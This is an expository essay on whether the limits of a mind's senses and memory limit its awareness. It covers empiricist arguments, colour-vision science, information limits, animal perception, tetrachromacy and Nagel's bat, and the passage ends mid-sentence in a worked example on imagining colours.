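# Do the limits of perception and memory limit the kinds of awareness a mind can have?

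## The claim that a mind's equipment limits its awareness

Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how far a mind's senses and memory determine what it can be aware of. A person born completely blind seems to lack an awareness of how red looks that no description can supply. Another creature might perceive things but retain nothing from one moment to the next. Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, thought that some animals live this way or close to it, and that they know nothing outside the act of perceiving. Such a creature may hear every note of a melody, but nothing of the first note remains when the second sounds, so it seems unable to hear the tune rise.

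Blindness removes visual experience but leaves sounds and smells intact. Losing all retention would impair every sense, since a creature that retained nothing would notice neither a bath cooling nor a tone rising.

Some people conclude from cases like these that the senses, memory and processing power of any system, whether animal, person or machine, limit what it can be aware of. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "aware" means.

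### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A system is aware of a kind of content only if its internal states can differ as that content differs, in a form that its awareness can use.
2. A system without the relevant sense, or without enough memory and processing power, has no such states.
3. So a system of that sort lacks awareness of that kind of content.

"Content" means what a mental state is about or presents, such as a colour or a past event.

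Premise 1 is close to a truism. If red things and green things leave a system in exactly the same state, nothing about the system depends on which is present, so it can hardly be aware of which it is. A system with N distinguishable states can tell apart at most N alternatives, so a single on-off detector can tell apart only two. The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose a creature's state depends only on the note it is hearing now. A high note then leaves it in the same state whether a low note or another high one came before, so nothing in the creature depends on whether the tune rose or stayed level. Storing the earlier note would help only if some further process compared the two notes, so processing power matters too.

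The claim includes the proviso about form because bodies register much that never reaches awareness. Sensors in the artery walls respond to blood pressure, and the brain adjusts the heartbeat in response, but people do not ordinarily feel their blood pressure. In *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas gave a similar maxim: "the received is in the receiver according to the mode of the receiver". In one of his examples, the senses take in the colour of gold without taking in any gold.

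Premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for awareness. A colour camera's internal states vary with colour, but few people think the camera sees anything. So the argument cannot show that a system is conscious. Someone using it must first assume that the system is conscious, and can then ask what its awareness leaves out.

Premise 2 is weaker, partly because "sense" can mean several things. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) distinguishes several elements: input from the outside world, a rich sort of experience, and an analogue or picture-like format of representation. Ordinary seeing has all of these, but imagery can occur without input, and unconscious perception has input without experience. If having a sense just means being able to have experiences of the relevant type, premise 2 is trivially true of experience, because anyone who cannot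 have visual experiences does not have them. If it means having a working input channel, such as eyes, premise 2 is the more substantive claim that nothing else could put the system into the required states, which could turn out to be false.

### Four readings of the conclusion

An experience is a conscious state, one that there is something it is like to be in: tasting coffee, say, or having a headache. Awareness is wider. It covers experiences, and it also covers consciously thinking or knowing that something is so, as when someone is aware that the shops close at six. Because the conclusion is about awareness, it could mean any of the following:

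- The system cannot have the experience.
- It cannot imagine the experience.
- It cannot form the concept.
- It cannot know the facts.

It is easy to slide from one to another, and colour shows why one shouldn't. Take experience and imagination. A woman who loses her sight at forty no longer sees red, but she may still picture it perfectly well. Visual imagery, as Chalmers notes, typically derives from the senses but can survive the loss of vision. His main version of the view that thought needs the senses requires only that a thinker *had* the capacity to sense at some time, which leaves room for someone who loses a sense and goes on thinking thoughts grounded in it. Premise 2 needs the same repair. What counts is whether a system has ever had the sense, or has got the required states from somewhere else. (The gap between having and imagining also drives Thomas Nagel's well-known example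 of the bat, whose experience of sonar people seem unable to imagine.)

A mind can also have an experience without the matching concept. An infant with normal eyes sees red long before it can think about colour as such. People disagree about whether someone blind from birth can have the concept without the experience. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), wrote flatly that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. He called the general principle behind this a familiar point and gave no data for it. Chalmers, however, thinks that a being without the sense could have the concept *red* incompletely, either by using the word to mean whatever other speakers mean by it or by grasping red's place in a mathematical structure. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because McGinn was speaking of the concept of an *experience*, and much of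 what people think about red concerns objects such as tomatoes and traffic lights. Experiments can test how much people born blind actually know about colour.

The argument fails most plainly for knowledge of facts. Suppose a blind pedestrian asks a companion whether the light at a crossing is red or green. The answer puts her into an internal state that differs with the colour of the light, and her awareness can use that state, since she consciously decides whether to cross. She has therefore met the condition in premise 1 through hearing. This makes premise 2 false if awareness means knowing that the light is red, even if it is true when awareness means seeing red.

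The distinction between qualitative and structural content helps explain the result. *Qualitative content* is how something appears, such as the look of red, while *structural content* is about relations, including similarity, order, number and cause. The fact that orange is closer to red than to green is structural, and a sentence can convey it to someone who has never seen those colours. Chalmers makes a similar distinction within human thought. He holds that largely experiential contents, tied to things like colour and space, come mostly from acquaintance with experience, while the more abstract contents of logic, mathematics and causation come mostly from the role that concepts play in a person's thinking. If he is right, a missing sense should mainly impair experiential contents.

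### The empiricist case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) describes two sides in the historical dispute over where ideas come from. Nativists hold that human nature supplies some ideas or knowledge from the start, while empiricists tend to think the mind starts blank and gets everything from perception. Empiricists especially liked to cite people born blind as evidence.

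Aristotle held that anyone who loses a sense loses a corresponding portion of knowledge. People learn either by demonstration, which starts from general truths, or by induction, which starts from particular cases. They can reach the general truths only through induction, and only perception gives them the particular cases. Without the sense, they therefore can't learn the related truths in either way. This argument is about knowing facts, and its weakness is that it leaves out learning by being told. Aristotle could answer that hearsay falls short of scientific knowledge, which was his main concern. But then losing a sense rules out only that demanding kind of knowledge, and a person can still know facts by being told them.

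Aquinas used the example of a man born blind to argue against Plato. He reasoned that if the soul had innate images of all intelligible things, such a man would have knowledge of colours, but he has none. Aquinas thought this last point too obvious to need support. It is obvious only that the man doesn't know how colours look, which is different from knowing facts about them.

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, told a well-known story about a blind man who studied books and questioned his friends about colours. One day the man boasted that he now understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant the answer to be absurd, and he had a theory of why the man was bound to fail. A definition conveys an idea by listing its parts, and the idea of a simple quality has no parts to list. Someone who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow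 can learn from a description what a rainbow is, but no description can convey scarlet to someone who has never seen it. The trumpet answer is perhaps less silly than Locke supposed, since it puts scarlet at the intense end of a scale, where many sighted people would put it too. It captures some of the structure of colour experience but doesn't convey what scarlet looks like.

The economist and philosopher Adam Smith, in *The Essays of Adam Smith*, thought that a man born blind might learn to tell coloured surfaces apart and name their colours correctly, and might gain some imperfect notion of what causes the sensations. But he would still have no better idea of the sensations themselves than Locke's blind man, who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

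The most systematic version comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume divided everything in the mind into impressions, which are lively and include sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are their fainter images in thinking. He divided both into simple and complex. Complex ideas can be new, as when Hume imagined a city with pavements of gold and walls of ruby without having seen one. But his copy principle, as philosophers now call it, holds that every simple idea first arises from a simple impression that it exactly represents.

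Hume argued in stages that simple impressions cause simple ideas. He held that the two always come in matching pairs, too regularly for chance, so one must cause the other. The impression always comes first. To give a child the idea of scarlet, we show the child something scarlet; we don't try to produce the sensation by first exciting the idea. As confirmation, Hume added that someone born blind or deaf lacks both the impressions of the missing sense and the matching ideas. The same holds for someone whose senses work but who has never encountered the right object, which is why nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of pineapple without having eaten some.

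Hume used the word "idea" both for mental images and for whatever people think with, so he did not distinguish failing to imagine a colour from failing to have the concept of it. His evidence is good for images but shows much less about concepts, unless one already agrees that a concept is a faint image.

### Different in kind, or only in amount

Hume also gave a counterexample to his own principle. He imagined a man who has enjoyed his sight for thirty years and knows every colour except one shade of blue. If someone lays out all the other blues from deepest to lightest, the man will notice a gap where the neighbouring shades differ too much. Hume believed the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. He granted that this breaks his principle but dismissed the case as too singular to matter.

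A limit on perception or memory might leave a mind with less of some kind of content, or without that kind altogether. Hume's man who has never seen one shade of blue has only slightly less colour content, and he can imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. A person born blind has no neighbouring colours to work from. Similarly, someone who can hold three tones in mind where most people hold four hears somewhat less of a tune, while a creature that holds none hears no tune at all. As a rough test, a system lacks only an amount of content if it could reach what is missing by filling in between contents it has, or by combining them as Hume combined gold with a city. Otherwise, it lacks a kind. The test leaves some cases unclear, such as people who see colours but cannot tell red from green. Still, an argument that shows only a shortage of amount does not show that a whole kind of awareness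 is out of reach.

### Limits on this system and limits on any system

Rationalists denied that all ideas come from the senses, and their best examples were abstract ideas such as equality rather than colours. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates points out that people judge the equal things they see to fall short of perfect equality. He argues that they must already know what equality is to make that comparison, and that since they have used their senses from birth, they must have known it before they were born. Few readers now accept that conclusion, but one can reject it and still hold that the idea of equality is not a copy of any sensation. Socrates himself grants that people need sight or touch to bring the idea to mind.

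In *Meditations on First Philosophy*, René Descartes compared a triangle with a thousand-sided figure. He could understand both equally easily, but he could clearly picture only the triangle. His image of the thousand-sided figure was a blur that would have served equally well for some other many-sided figure, and it did not help him work out the figure's properties. So a mind can conceive of something without imagining it, which Hume's "ideas" leave no room for. Equality and the number of a figure's sides are structural contents, while the empiricists had drawn their examples from scarlet and the taste of pineapple. To that extent, the two camps could both be right.

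Descartes, however, argued that even ideas of colour depend on an inborn faculty. In a passage that *Descartes's Secular Semantics* quotes, he argued that only motions reach the mind through the sense organs, and that these motions do not resemble colours or sounds at all. The mind must therefore use its inborn faculty to form those ideas, with the motions serving as the occasion. This weakens Aquinas's argument from blindness. A blind man might have the faculty and lack only the occasion for using it, and if so, something other than an eye might in principle provide one.

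A limit on awareness may apply to one kind of mind and not to others. McGinn calls a mind's inability to perceive a given property *perceptual closure*. He treats it as relative to the type of mind, since different species perceive different properties and no species perceives them all without instruments. He treats *cognitive closure*, the inability to form a concept or understand a theory, in the same way. Chalmers likewise separates the claim that human thought requires the senses from the claim that all possible thought does. He points out that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the first claim and rejected the second, since they held that angels think without being able to sense. Limits found in people born blind may therefore result from how human beings develop, and a differently built mind might not share them.

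The creature without retention, by contrast, cannot register that the tune has risen if its state depends only on the present note. This holds whatever the creature is made of, because any change that let the earlier note affect its state would give it a memory. It might still be in a momentary state that *seems* like hearing a tune rise, much as a dream can seem to have a past, but that state would not be awareness of the earlier note.

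## How sense organs limit the differences an animal can register

Colour vision shows the limits of a sense organ clearly because its first step is simple. The human retina usually has three types of cone, the cells behind daylight colour vision. Vision scientists call them S, M and L cones, for short, middle and long wavelengths. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005) give their peak sensitivities as roughly 430, 530 and 560 nanometres in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*.

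Wavelength affects how likely a cone is to absorb a photon, the smallest unit of light, but the cone responds in the same way to every photon it absorbs. A bright light and a dimmer one closer to the cone's peak sensitivity can therefore produce the same response. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. *Color vision in insects* points out that, as a result, an eye with only one type of receptor cannot tell a change in wavelength from a change in brightness. An animal can see colour only by comparing the responses of different types of receptor.

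### A worked example

Suppose the M cones catch 10 of every 100 green photons (546 nanometres) and 5 of every 100 orange ones (590), while the L cones catch 9 of every 100 of either. Deep red photons (670) are harder to catch: the L cones get 1 in 100 and the M cones almost none. The S cones catch practically nothing at any of these wavelengths. These figures are invented, though they roughly follow the pattern in real cones. They give the following catches for three lights:

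| Light | S cones | M cones | L cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 green photons | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 2,000 orange photons | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| 1,000 green and 9,000 red photons mixed | 0 | 100 | 180 |

Someone with all three cone types can tell the green light from the orange one, because the L cones catch twice as many photons from the orange. Someone who lacks L cones gets 0 and 100 from both lights. No later processing can help, since whatever the brain computes, it has to compute from 0 and 100, and the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same result. (Real nerve cells are noisy, so the result would vary from one occasion to the next, but it would vary in the same way for both lights.)

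The three-cone eye also cannot distinguish the lights in the last two rows. The mixture contains no orange photons, yet it excites every cone type exactly as the orange light does. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Colour screens depend on them to produce a convincing orange with only red, green and blue pixels.

### The general bound

The same reasoning applies to any sense. Let X be the state of the world, such as which light is shining, let R be the signals from the receptors, and let B be the resulting state of the brain. If X affects B only through R, then

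I(X;B) ≤ I(X;R)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality therefore means that the brain state cannot carry more information about the world than the receptor signals do. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* gives the formula for nerve responses, which in the present notation is

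I(X;R) = Σ p(x,r) log₂ [ p(x|r) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of a particular light x before the receptors' signals are known, and p(x|r) is its probability given the signals r. The sum runs over every combination of light and signals, and p(x,r) weights each combination by how often it occurs.

If the green and orange lights are equally likely, p(x) is ½ for each. In the three-cone eye, the signals identify which light is on, so the probability of the right answer rises to 1. The ratio is then 2 and its logarithm is 1, so the receptors supply one bit. In the eye without L cones, the probability stays at ½, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the receptors supply no information about which light is on. If all three lights in the table are equally likely, identifying the light every time would take about 1.58 bits, but the three-cone eye supplies about 0.92.

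Processing can make information easier to use, for instance by sharpening edges, but it cannot create information about the world, and in practice it loses a good deal. The human eye has about 100 million rods, the receptors for dim light, and about 5 million cones, but according to *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* only about a million nerve fibres lead from the eye to the brain.

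Either the receptors or the wiring behind them can set the practical limit on what an animal sees, depending on how fast the stimulus changes. Horwitz (2020), in *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system*, compared simulated cones, cells in the relay station between eye and cortex, and monkeys' judgements of faint drifting patterns. For fast changes, nearly all the information loss occurred as the cones converted light into electrical signals, and only about 5% occurred beyond the relay station. For slow changes, information was lost mainly between the cones and the relay station.

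### Ways round the bound

The inequality assumes that the receptor signals are the only route from the world to the brain, and often they aren't.

An animal can also inherit information about its environment. Natural selection can build regular features into a brain, such as the fact that light usually comes from above, because ancestors whose brains fit those features were more likely to survive. This can make an animal mostly right about things it cannot detect. If orange lights are nine times as common as green ones in its habitat, an animal without L cones that treats both as orange will be right 90% of the time. It still registers no difference between them, so the mutual information I(X;B) is still zero.

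Memory and testimony bring in information from other times and other senses. A colour-blind man may remember that the shop assistant called his jumper red, and a blind pedestrian can ask about the traffic light and hear the answer. The inequality still holds when R includes everything that has ever reached any of their senses. But a limit on one sense at one moment is much less serious than a limit on all the senses over a lifetime, and arguments from blindness often confuse the two.

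Instruments change what reaches the receptors. If the person without L cones looks through plastic that blocks green and passes orange, the green light goes dark while the orange one stays bright. Instruments can also extend human vision beyond its usual range of about 380 to 740 nanometres. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* (Weener, Khachatryan and Baziyan, 2026) describes contact lenses that convert near-infrared light into visible light, so that wearers can see infrared patterns. The wearers learn new facts about their surroundings by seeing ordinary visible colours, so an instrument can supply the information from a missing sense without supplying a new kind of experience.

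### Different animals, different surroundings

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives and acts in it. His best-known example was the tick, which responds to the smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin, to warmth and to touch, and to very little else. Two animals in the same meadow can therefore have quite different *Umwelten*. One reason is that sense organs use a lot of energy, as *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* notes, so selection tends to favour ones that pick up what matters to the animal and ignore much of the rest.

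Many animals register things that people cannot. Weener and colleagues list birds that see ultraviolet, pit vipers that detect infrared through a heat-sensitive organ, and mantis shrimps that detect the polarisation of light, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Reindeer also see ultraviolet, which helps them find food against snow. They can do this without a special receptor because their corneas and lenses let ultraviolet through, whereas the human lens blocks it.

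An animal with more types of receptor does not necessarily perceive finer differences. Mantis shrimps, which are predatory crustaceans, have at least twelve types of colour receptor, more than any other known animal except possibly some butterflies. Streets, England and Marshall (2022) report in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* that an eye that compares its receptors needs only about four types to pick up almost all the colour information on Earth. *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014) found that mantis shrimps were surprisingly poor at telling wavelengths apart. They could separate two lights only if the wavelengths differed by 15 to 25 nanometres, compared with 1 to 8 for humans and 5 to 20 for honeybees.

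One explanation is that mantis shrimps largely skip the step of comparing signals from different receptors. On this "barcode" hypothesis, the brain sorts colours by which receptors respond most, so it treats two nearby wavelengths as the same colour if they excite the same receptor most strongly, even though the receptor signals differ. Such a system would recognise colours faster but distinguish them less finely.

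The barcode hypothesis cannot fully explain how mantis shrimps see colour. Pale colours and greys excite the twelve receptor types in similar patterns, so an animal relying only on the barcode should confuse them, but Streets and colleagues found that mantis shrimps could learn to tell them apart. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, then trained mantis shrimps to take food from a coloured cable tie rather than from two grey ones, and covered the tanks with filters of the same colour as the target, so that under a green filter, for example, the grey ties also reflected mostly green light. Animals trained on green or red still chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, where guessing would give one third. Those trained on blue did so 40% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing, perhaps because blue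 and grey differed so little under the blue filter. Wang and Marshall conclude that the animals compare some receptor signals and bin others. Only 20 of the 69 animals they trained performed reliably enough in natural light to count, so the details may change, but the success with green and red is hard to explain by binning alone.

### Women with four types of cone

Some women have four types of cone. The genes for the M and L pigments lie on the X chromosome, and each of a woman's cells uses only one of her two X chromosomes. If one of these chromosomes carries a gene for a pigment with shifted sensitivity, some of her cones will contain that pigment and others the normal ones. About 12% of women carry genes for the mild colour deficiencies that such pigments cause.

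*The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the fourth cone type gives these women an extra dimension of colour. On each trial a woman saw three brief flashes, two of pure orange light and one of a red-green mixture, and had to pick the odd one out. The experimenters varied the proportion of red in the mixture and the brightness of the orange. An ordinary observer will fail at some combination because the two lights match, as they do in the table above. A fourth cone type could break the match by catching different numbers of photons from the two lights, say 150 from the orange and 127 from the mixture.

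Of the 25 carriers who took this test, 24 failed where ordinary observers fail. The remaining woman, cDa29, made no errors and did equally well two months later. Jordan and Mollon, in *Tetrachromacy*, call her a strong tetrachromat, meaning she needs four lights to match any colour, where most people need three. A weak tetrachromat has four cone types but still needs only three lights.

Some of the 24 failures may have occurred because the eye supplied too little extra information for the brain to use. In many carriers, the extra pigment may be very close to a normal one, whereas Jordan and Mollon estimate that cDa29's is about 12 nanometres from her L-cone pigment. They also point out that researchers usually find carriers through their colour-deficient sons. This method may miss the best candidates, because it tends to find families with severe deficiencies and closely spaced pigments.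 In another test, using coloured surfaces, four of nine carriers could make distinctions that ordinary observers cannot. An extra type of cone therefore makes an extra dimension of colour possible, but whether a woman perceives it depends on the spacing of the pigments, the arrangement of the cones and how the brain processes their signals.

It is harder to establish what colours look like to cDa29. The philosopher C. L. Hardin doubted that her experience was radically different from other people's. In *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, Newall (2025) takes him to mean that she sees finer gradations of familiar colours. That would give her more colour content of the same kind, like Hume's man acquiring his missing shade of blue. Newall himself argues that she sees at least one elementary colour that other people can neither see nor imagine, which would be a new kind of content. He compares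 her to someone who begins to see red and green after seeing only blue and yellow.

Geometry gives Newall some support. Ordinary colours vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness). A four-dimensional range of shades cannot fit into three dimensions without merging distinct shades or moving similar ones apart. So if her experience has four dimensions, some of it must lie outside the familiar range. The new dimension need not look like an extra hue, however, and a discrimination test cannot show whether it does.

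### Why there is no single scale

People with a colour deficiency can see some colour differences that others miss. In deuteranomaly, the most common deficiency, a second long-wave pigment replaces the normal M pigment. Bosten and colleagues found that this gives men with the condition a colour dimension of their own, although they confuse some colours that other people can tell apart.

Comparisons between species raise the same problem on a larger scale. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that no single scale runs from less conscious animals to more conscious ones. They propose five dimensions:

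- Perceptual richness is the level of detail in what an animal consciously perceives. It applies to one sense at a time, since elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed visual ones.
- Evaluative richness concerns how finely experiences vary in feeling good or bad. Rats will put up with a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh the two against each other.
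- Unity is the extent to which an animal has one point of view at a time. Birds lack the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, and most pigeons cannot use one eye to do a task they have learned with certain parts of the other eye's visual field.
- Temporality covers the flow of experience from moment to moment and, over longer spans, remembering and planning.
- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. It ranges from telling one's own movements apart from outside events to recognising oneself as the subject of experiences.

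"Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" divides perceptual richness in vision into three parts. *Bandwidth* is how much the animal experiences at once, *acuity* is how many just-noticeable differences it is sensitive to, and *categorisation power* is its ability to sort what it perceives into high-level categories. If one species does better than another on all three, its visual experience is richer. If it does better on one and worse on another, there may be no answer to which is richer overall. A mantis shrimp, if conscious, might be an example, because it has low acuity for colour but sorts colours quickly and well.

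Birch and colleagues argue against ranking consciousness on a single scale. Doctors have long graded patients from coma to full wakefulness, and critics object that a single grade hides important differences. Birch and colleagues think the differences between species are probably greater still, and that asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". A decathlon can combine very different abilities into one score because its events have agreed weights, but nobody has a comparable reason for deciding how much unity should count relative to acuity.

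The list of dimensions is provisional. In *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, Hansen (2024) notes that other researchers use eight or ten dimensions and that an animal's profile can change during its life. For example, a caterpillar's simple eyes detect little more than light and dark, while the butterfly has compound eyes.

Perceptual richness is the only one of the five dimensions that depends directly on the sense organs. Poor eyes limit visual detail, but they do not determine how unified an animal's experience is or how strongly things feel good or bad to it.

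### Experience that leaves details out

An animal with low acuity might see a precise but inaccurate world. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, the philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell suggests another possibility, which she calls sparse experience, where an object could look coloured without looking any particular colour. Thoughts often leave details open in this way. For example, a person can think of a man walking into a bar without thinking of him as tall or short. Yetter-Chappell claims that sensory experience can do the same, and that this differs from ordinary blur. A printer could reproduce exactly how a blurred letter looks by specifying every dot, but it could not print a patch that is coloured but no particular colour.

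Her main example is colour at the edge of vision. She stares straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle off to one side. It looks coloured, light and definitely not red, but not any specific shade. This fits the anatomy, since the edge of the retina has far fewer cones per unit area than the centre, and the brain pools their signals.

Neither introspection nor anatomy would be enough alone. People can be wrong about their own experience, and anatomy can be a poor guide to it. For example, the eye has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, yet someone with one eye closed sees no hole there, because the brain fills it in. Yetter-Chappell argues that when anatomy and introspection agree, the simplest explanation is that the experience really is sparse. A sceptic could say that the bottle does look a definite colour, but that the colour flickers or people cannot keep it in mind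 long enough to name it. She would answer that this adds hidden detail for no reason. That seems fair, though her argument then relies heavily on what people report about the corner of their eye.

She then extends the idea with a principle she calls More of the Same, which holds that if experience can be somewhat sparse along some dimension, nothing in principle prevents it from being sparser. Barn owls locate sounds to within two or three degrees. A philosophical owl might find it inconceivable that anyone could hear a baby crying without hearing exactly where, yet people do so constantly. Similarly, another creature might *see* a tree as somewhere to the right without seeing it in a more precise location. She applies the principle even to a triangle that is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, which the philosopher George Berkeley thought nobody could picture. She admits that she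 can't picture it either, but thinks a differently built mind might. She thinks artificial minds could have especially sparse experiences, since engineers can change every part of their design.

The principle is plausible for small steps. If an experience can leave open whether something is red or orange, perhaps another can leave open whether it is red, orange or purple. It is less clear that the steps can go on for ever. An experience that left open every hue, every degree of brightness and every location might no longer be a visual experience. Her argument also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't establish which animals, if any, see the world this way.

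### Registering without experiencing, and experiencing without input

Information can pass through the eyes and guide behaviour without producing any experience that the person can report. In blindsight, which results from damage to the brain's primary visual cortex, people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still use visual information about objects there to guide their actions. Birch and colleagues describe similar results in monkeys with damage to the same area. The monkeys had learned to indicate whether a stimulus was present. They indicated that it was absent, but still used information about it when the experimenters made them choose. There is some evidence of similar cases in hearing and smell.

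On the standard interpretation, people with blindsight have no conscious experience of what they respond to. A rival view is that they have faint, degraded experiences that they hesitate to call seeing. If the standard view is right, their brains register differences in a form unavailable to awareness, which is why the opening argument needed its condition about form.

Blindsight also weakens any inference that an animal experiences the differences it can detect. A mantis shrimp that picks the green cable tie has registered a difference but may not experience it. Birch and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of learning that seem to need consciousness in humans. For example, when a tone sounds and, after a gap, a puff of air hits the eye, people seem to learn the connection only if they consciously notice both events and their order. If an animal learns it too, that is some evidence of conscious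 perception, though Birch and colleagues do not consider it conclusive.

Experience can also occur without matching input. People dream of sunlit streets while lying in the dark. Some people who lose their sight later have vivid visual hallucinations, and most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it, often painfully. A dreamer's brain states may carry almost no information about the bedroom, yet they vary as richly as the dream does. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits how closely brain states can track the world, not how varied those states can be or what it is like to be in them.

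Dreams and phantom limbs refute the second premise of the opening argument if that premise requires working eyes or a working limb. They fit the repaired version, since dreamers have usually seen things for years and amputees once had the limb. Some people born without a limb also report feeling one, which is a harder case. Their sense of the limb may come from inherited brain structure, from their other limbs or from watching other people. But someone with one real arm already knows how an arm feels, so a phantom second arm is another experience of a familiar kind.

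## Whether we can imagine experiences we cannot have

People can dream in the dark and picture a beach in the middle of a dull meeting, so someone who lacks a sense might hope to imagine what it is like to have it. The best-known argument against this hope comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*

### Nagel's argument

Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, which means that there is something it is like to be a bat. They are mammals, and he sees no more reason to doubt that they have experiences than to doubt it of mice or whales. Most bats find their way mainly by sonar, or echolocation. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and from the echoes they can judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as people can by sight. Nagel claims that sonar doesn't work like any human sense, so there is no reason to suppose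 that it feels like anything people can experience or imagine. People imagine things using material from their own experience. They can add to this material, take parts away or modify it, but Nagel thinks that no combination of these changes would let them imagine the bat's experience.

In a footnote, he explains why he thinks imagination is so limited. To imagine an object, such as a tree, people put themselves into a state like seeing it. To imagine an experience, they put themselves into a state like the experience itself, so anyone who imagines a headache has to produce something a little like one. If this is right, only a mind that can get into sonar-like states can imagine what sonar is like.

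When we try to imagine an experience we cannot have, we can easily imagine something else by mistake. Nagel considers picturing himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic. He wants to know what it is like for the bat, but this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. He argues that even if he were slowly turning into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like.

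Nagel thinks people can form what he calls a schematic conception of the bat's experience. They can understand sonar as a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and bats presumably feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But people can't conceive the specific character of these experiences. Nagel also thinks that understanding comes in degrees and that the same problem arises between human beings, since he has no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. He later complained in *Objective bat phenomenology* that a critic had misread him as holding that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat.

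### The separate question about physicalism

Nagel used the bat to raise a larger problem for physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states. Scientists usually get closer to the nature of a thing by setting aside how it appears to human beings. A Martian without vision could understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. But a theory of experience has to explain how an experience appears to its subject, so a theory that leaves out the subject's point of view seems to leave out the very thing it has to explain. Nagel thought that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. He thought people might have evidence for it even without understanding it. Someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis might lock a caterpillar in a sterile safe and find a butterfly there weeks later. This person would have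 good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without understanding how it changed.

The puzzle about physicalism does not depend on any limit to imagination. Most people can imagine seeing red but still find it hard to understand how a brain process could be an experience of red. A physicalist can also agree that nobody can imagine what it is like to perceive by sonar, and explain this by saying that human brains can't get into the right state.

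Nagel ended by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would develop new concepts to describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who could never have them. He suggested starting by trying to explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. He expected the attempt to reach a limit eventually, and he rejected comparisons between red and the sound of a trumpet, but he thought it might convey the structure of perception. In *Objective Phenomenology*, the philosopher Andrew Lee defends a version of this idea, arguing that facts purely about the structure of experiences are objective in Nagel's sense. For example, a person who has never seen anything can learn that hues form a closed circle, whereas loudness runs from soft to loud without looping back. If Lee is right, the limit on understanding another creature's experience applies mainly to its qualitative content.

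### From imagining to having the concept

McGinn generalized the point about bats, arguing that the kinds of consciousness a mind has restrict the concepts of consciousness it can form. Put crudely, he said, nobody can form the concept of a conscious property without having that property.

McGinn concluded from this that people will never have a general explanation of how brains produce consciousness, even if they could find one for their own case. If scientists had a theory of exactly how a bat's brain gives rise to its sonar experiences, the theory would have to refer to those experiences, so anyone would need a concept of them to understand it. Either people could learn from the theory what sonar is like, which McGinn thinks impossible, or they could not understand it.

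The principle goes further than Nagel's argument. Nagel says that people must take up the bat's point of view even to form a conception of its experience, but he allows that they may do this roughly and so form a rough conception. He also hopes for an objective phenomenology, with new concepts that don't rely on imagination. McGinn doubts that an objective phenomenology is coherent, and adds that it would not explain how the subjective side of experience depends on the brain.

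The step from Nagel's claim to McGinn's assumes that having a concept of an experience requires having had it, or at least being able to imagine it. This is false for undemanding concepts. People can use the phrase "whatever bats feel when they echolocate" to refer to the right experiences and ask sensible questions about them. The assumption is plausible only for concepts that include knowing what the experience is like, and if McGinn's principle is limited to those, it adds much less to Nagel's claim.

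McGinn's later writing is less sweeping about bats. *Imagination, Knowledge, and Other Minds* says that people know quite well what being a bat is like in many respects, but cannot know it in others. *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?* argues that bats know what human experience is like, because they have all the human senses and one more. That seems hasty, because a bat may see and hear without ever thinking about seeing and hearing, let alone about how humans do it.

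### Filling a gap and adding a dimension

Taken literally, McGinn's crude formula conflicts with Hume's example of the missing shade of blue, which a man can supposedly picture without having seen it. Hume's only evidence was that his readers would agree, and most do. The principle therefore has to be about *kinds* of experience, and we need to explain why a missing shade is easier to imagine than a missing kind.

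Some simple arithmetic helps. Number the blues from 1 to 7 in order of darkness, and suppose the man has never seen number 4. He knows 3 and 5, and the missing shade lies halfway between them:

½ × 3 + ½ × 5 = 4

He also knows from every other pair what it is like for a blue to get one step darker. For the same reason, he could probably imagine number 8, which is a little darker than any blue he has seen.

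Now take a woman who has seen only black, white and grey. Give each of her experiences two numbers, the first for darkness and the second for colourfulness, meaning how far a colour differs from grey. The greys she knows are (3, 0), (5, 0) and so on. Blending two of them gives

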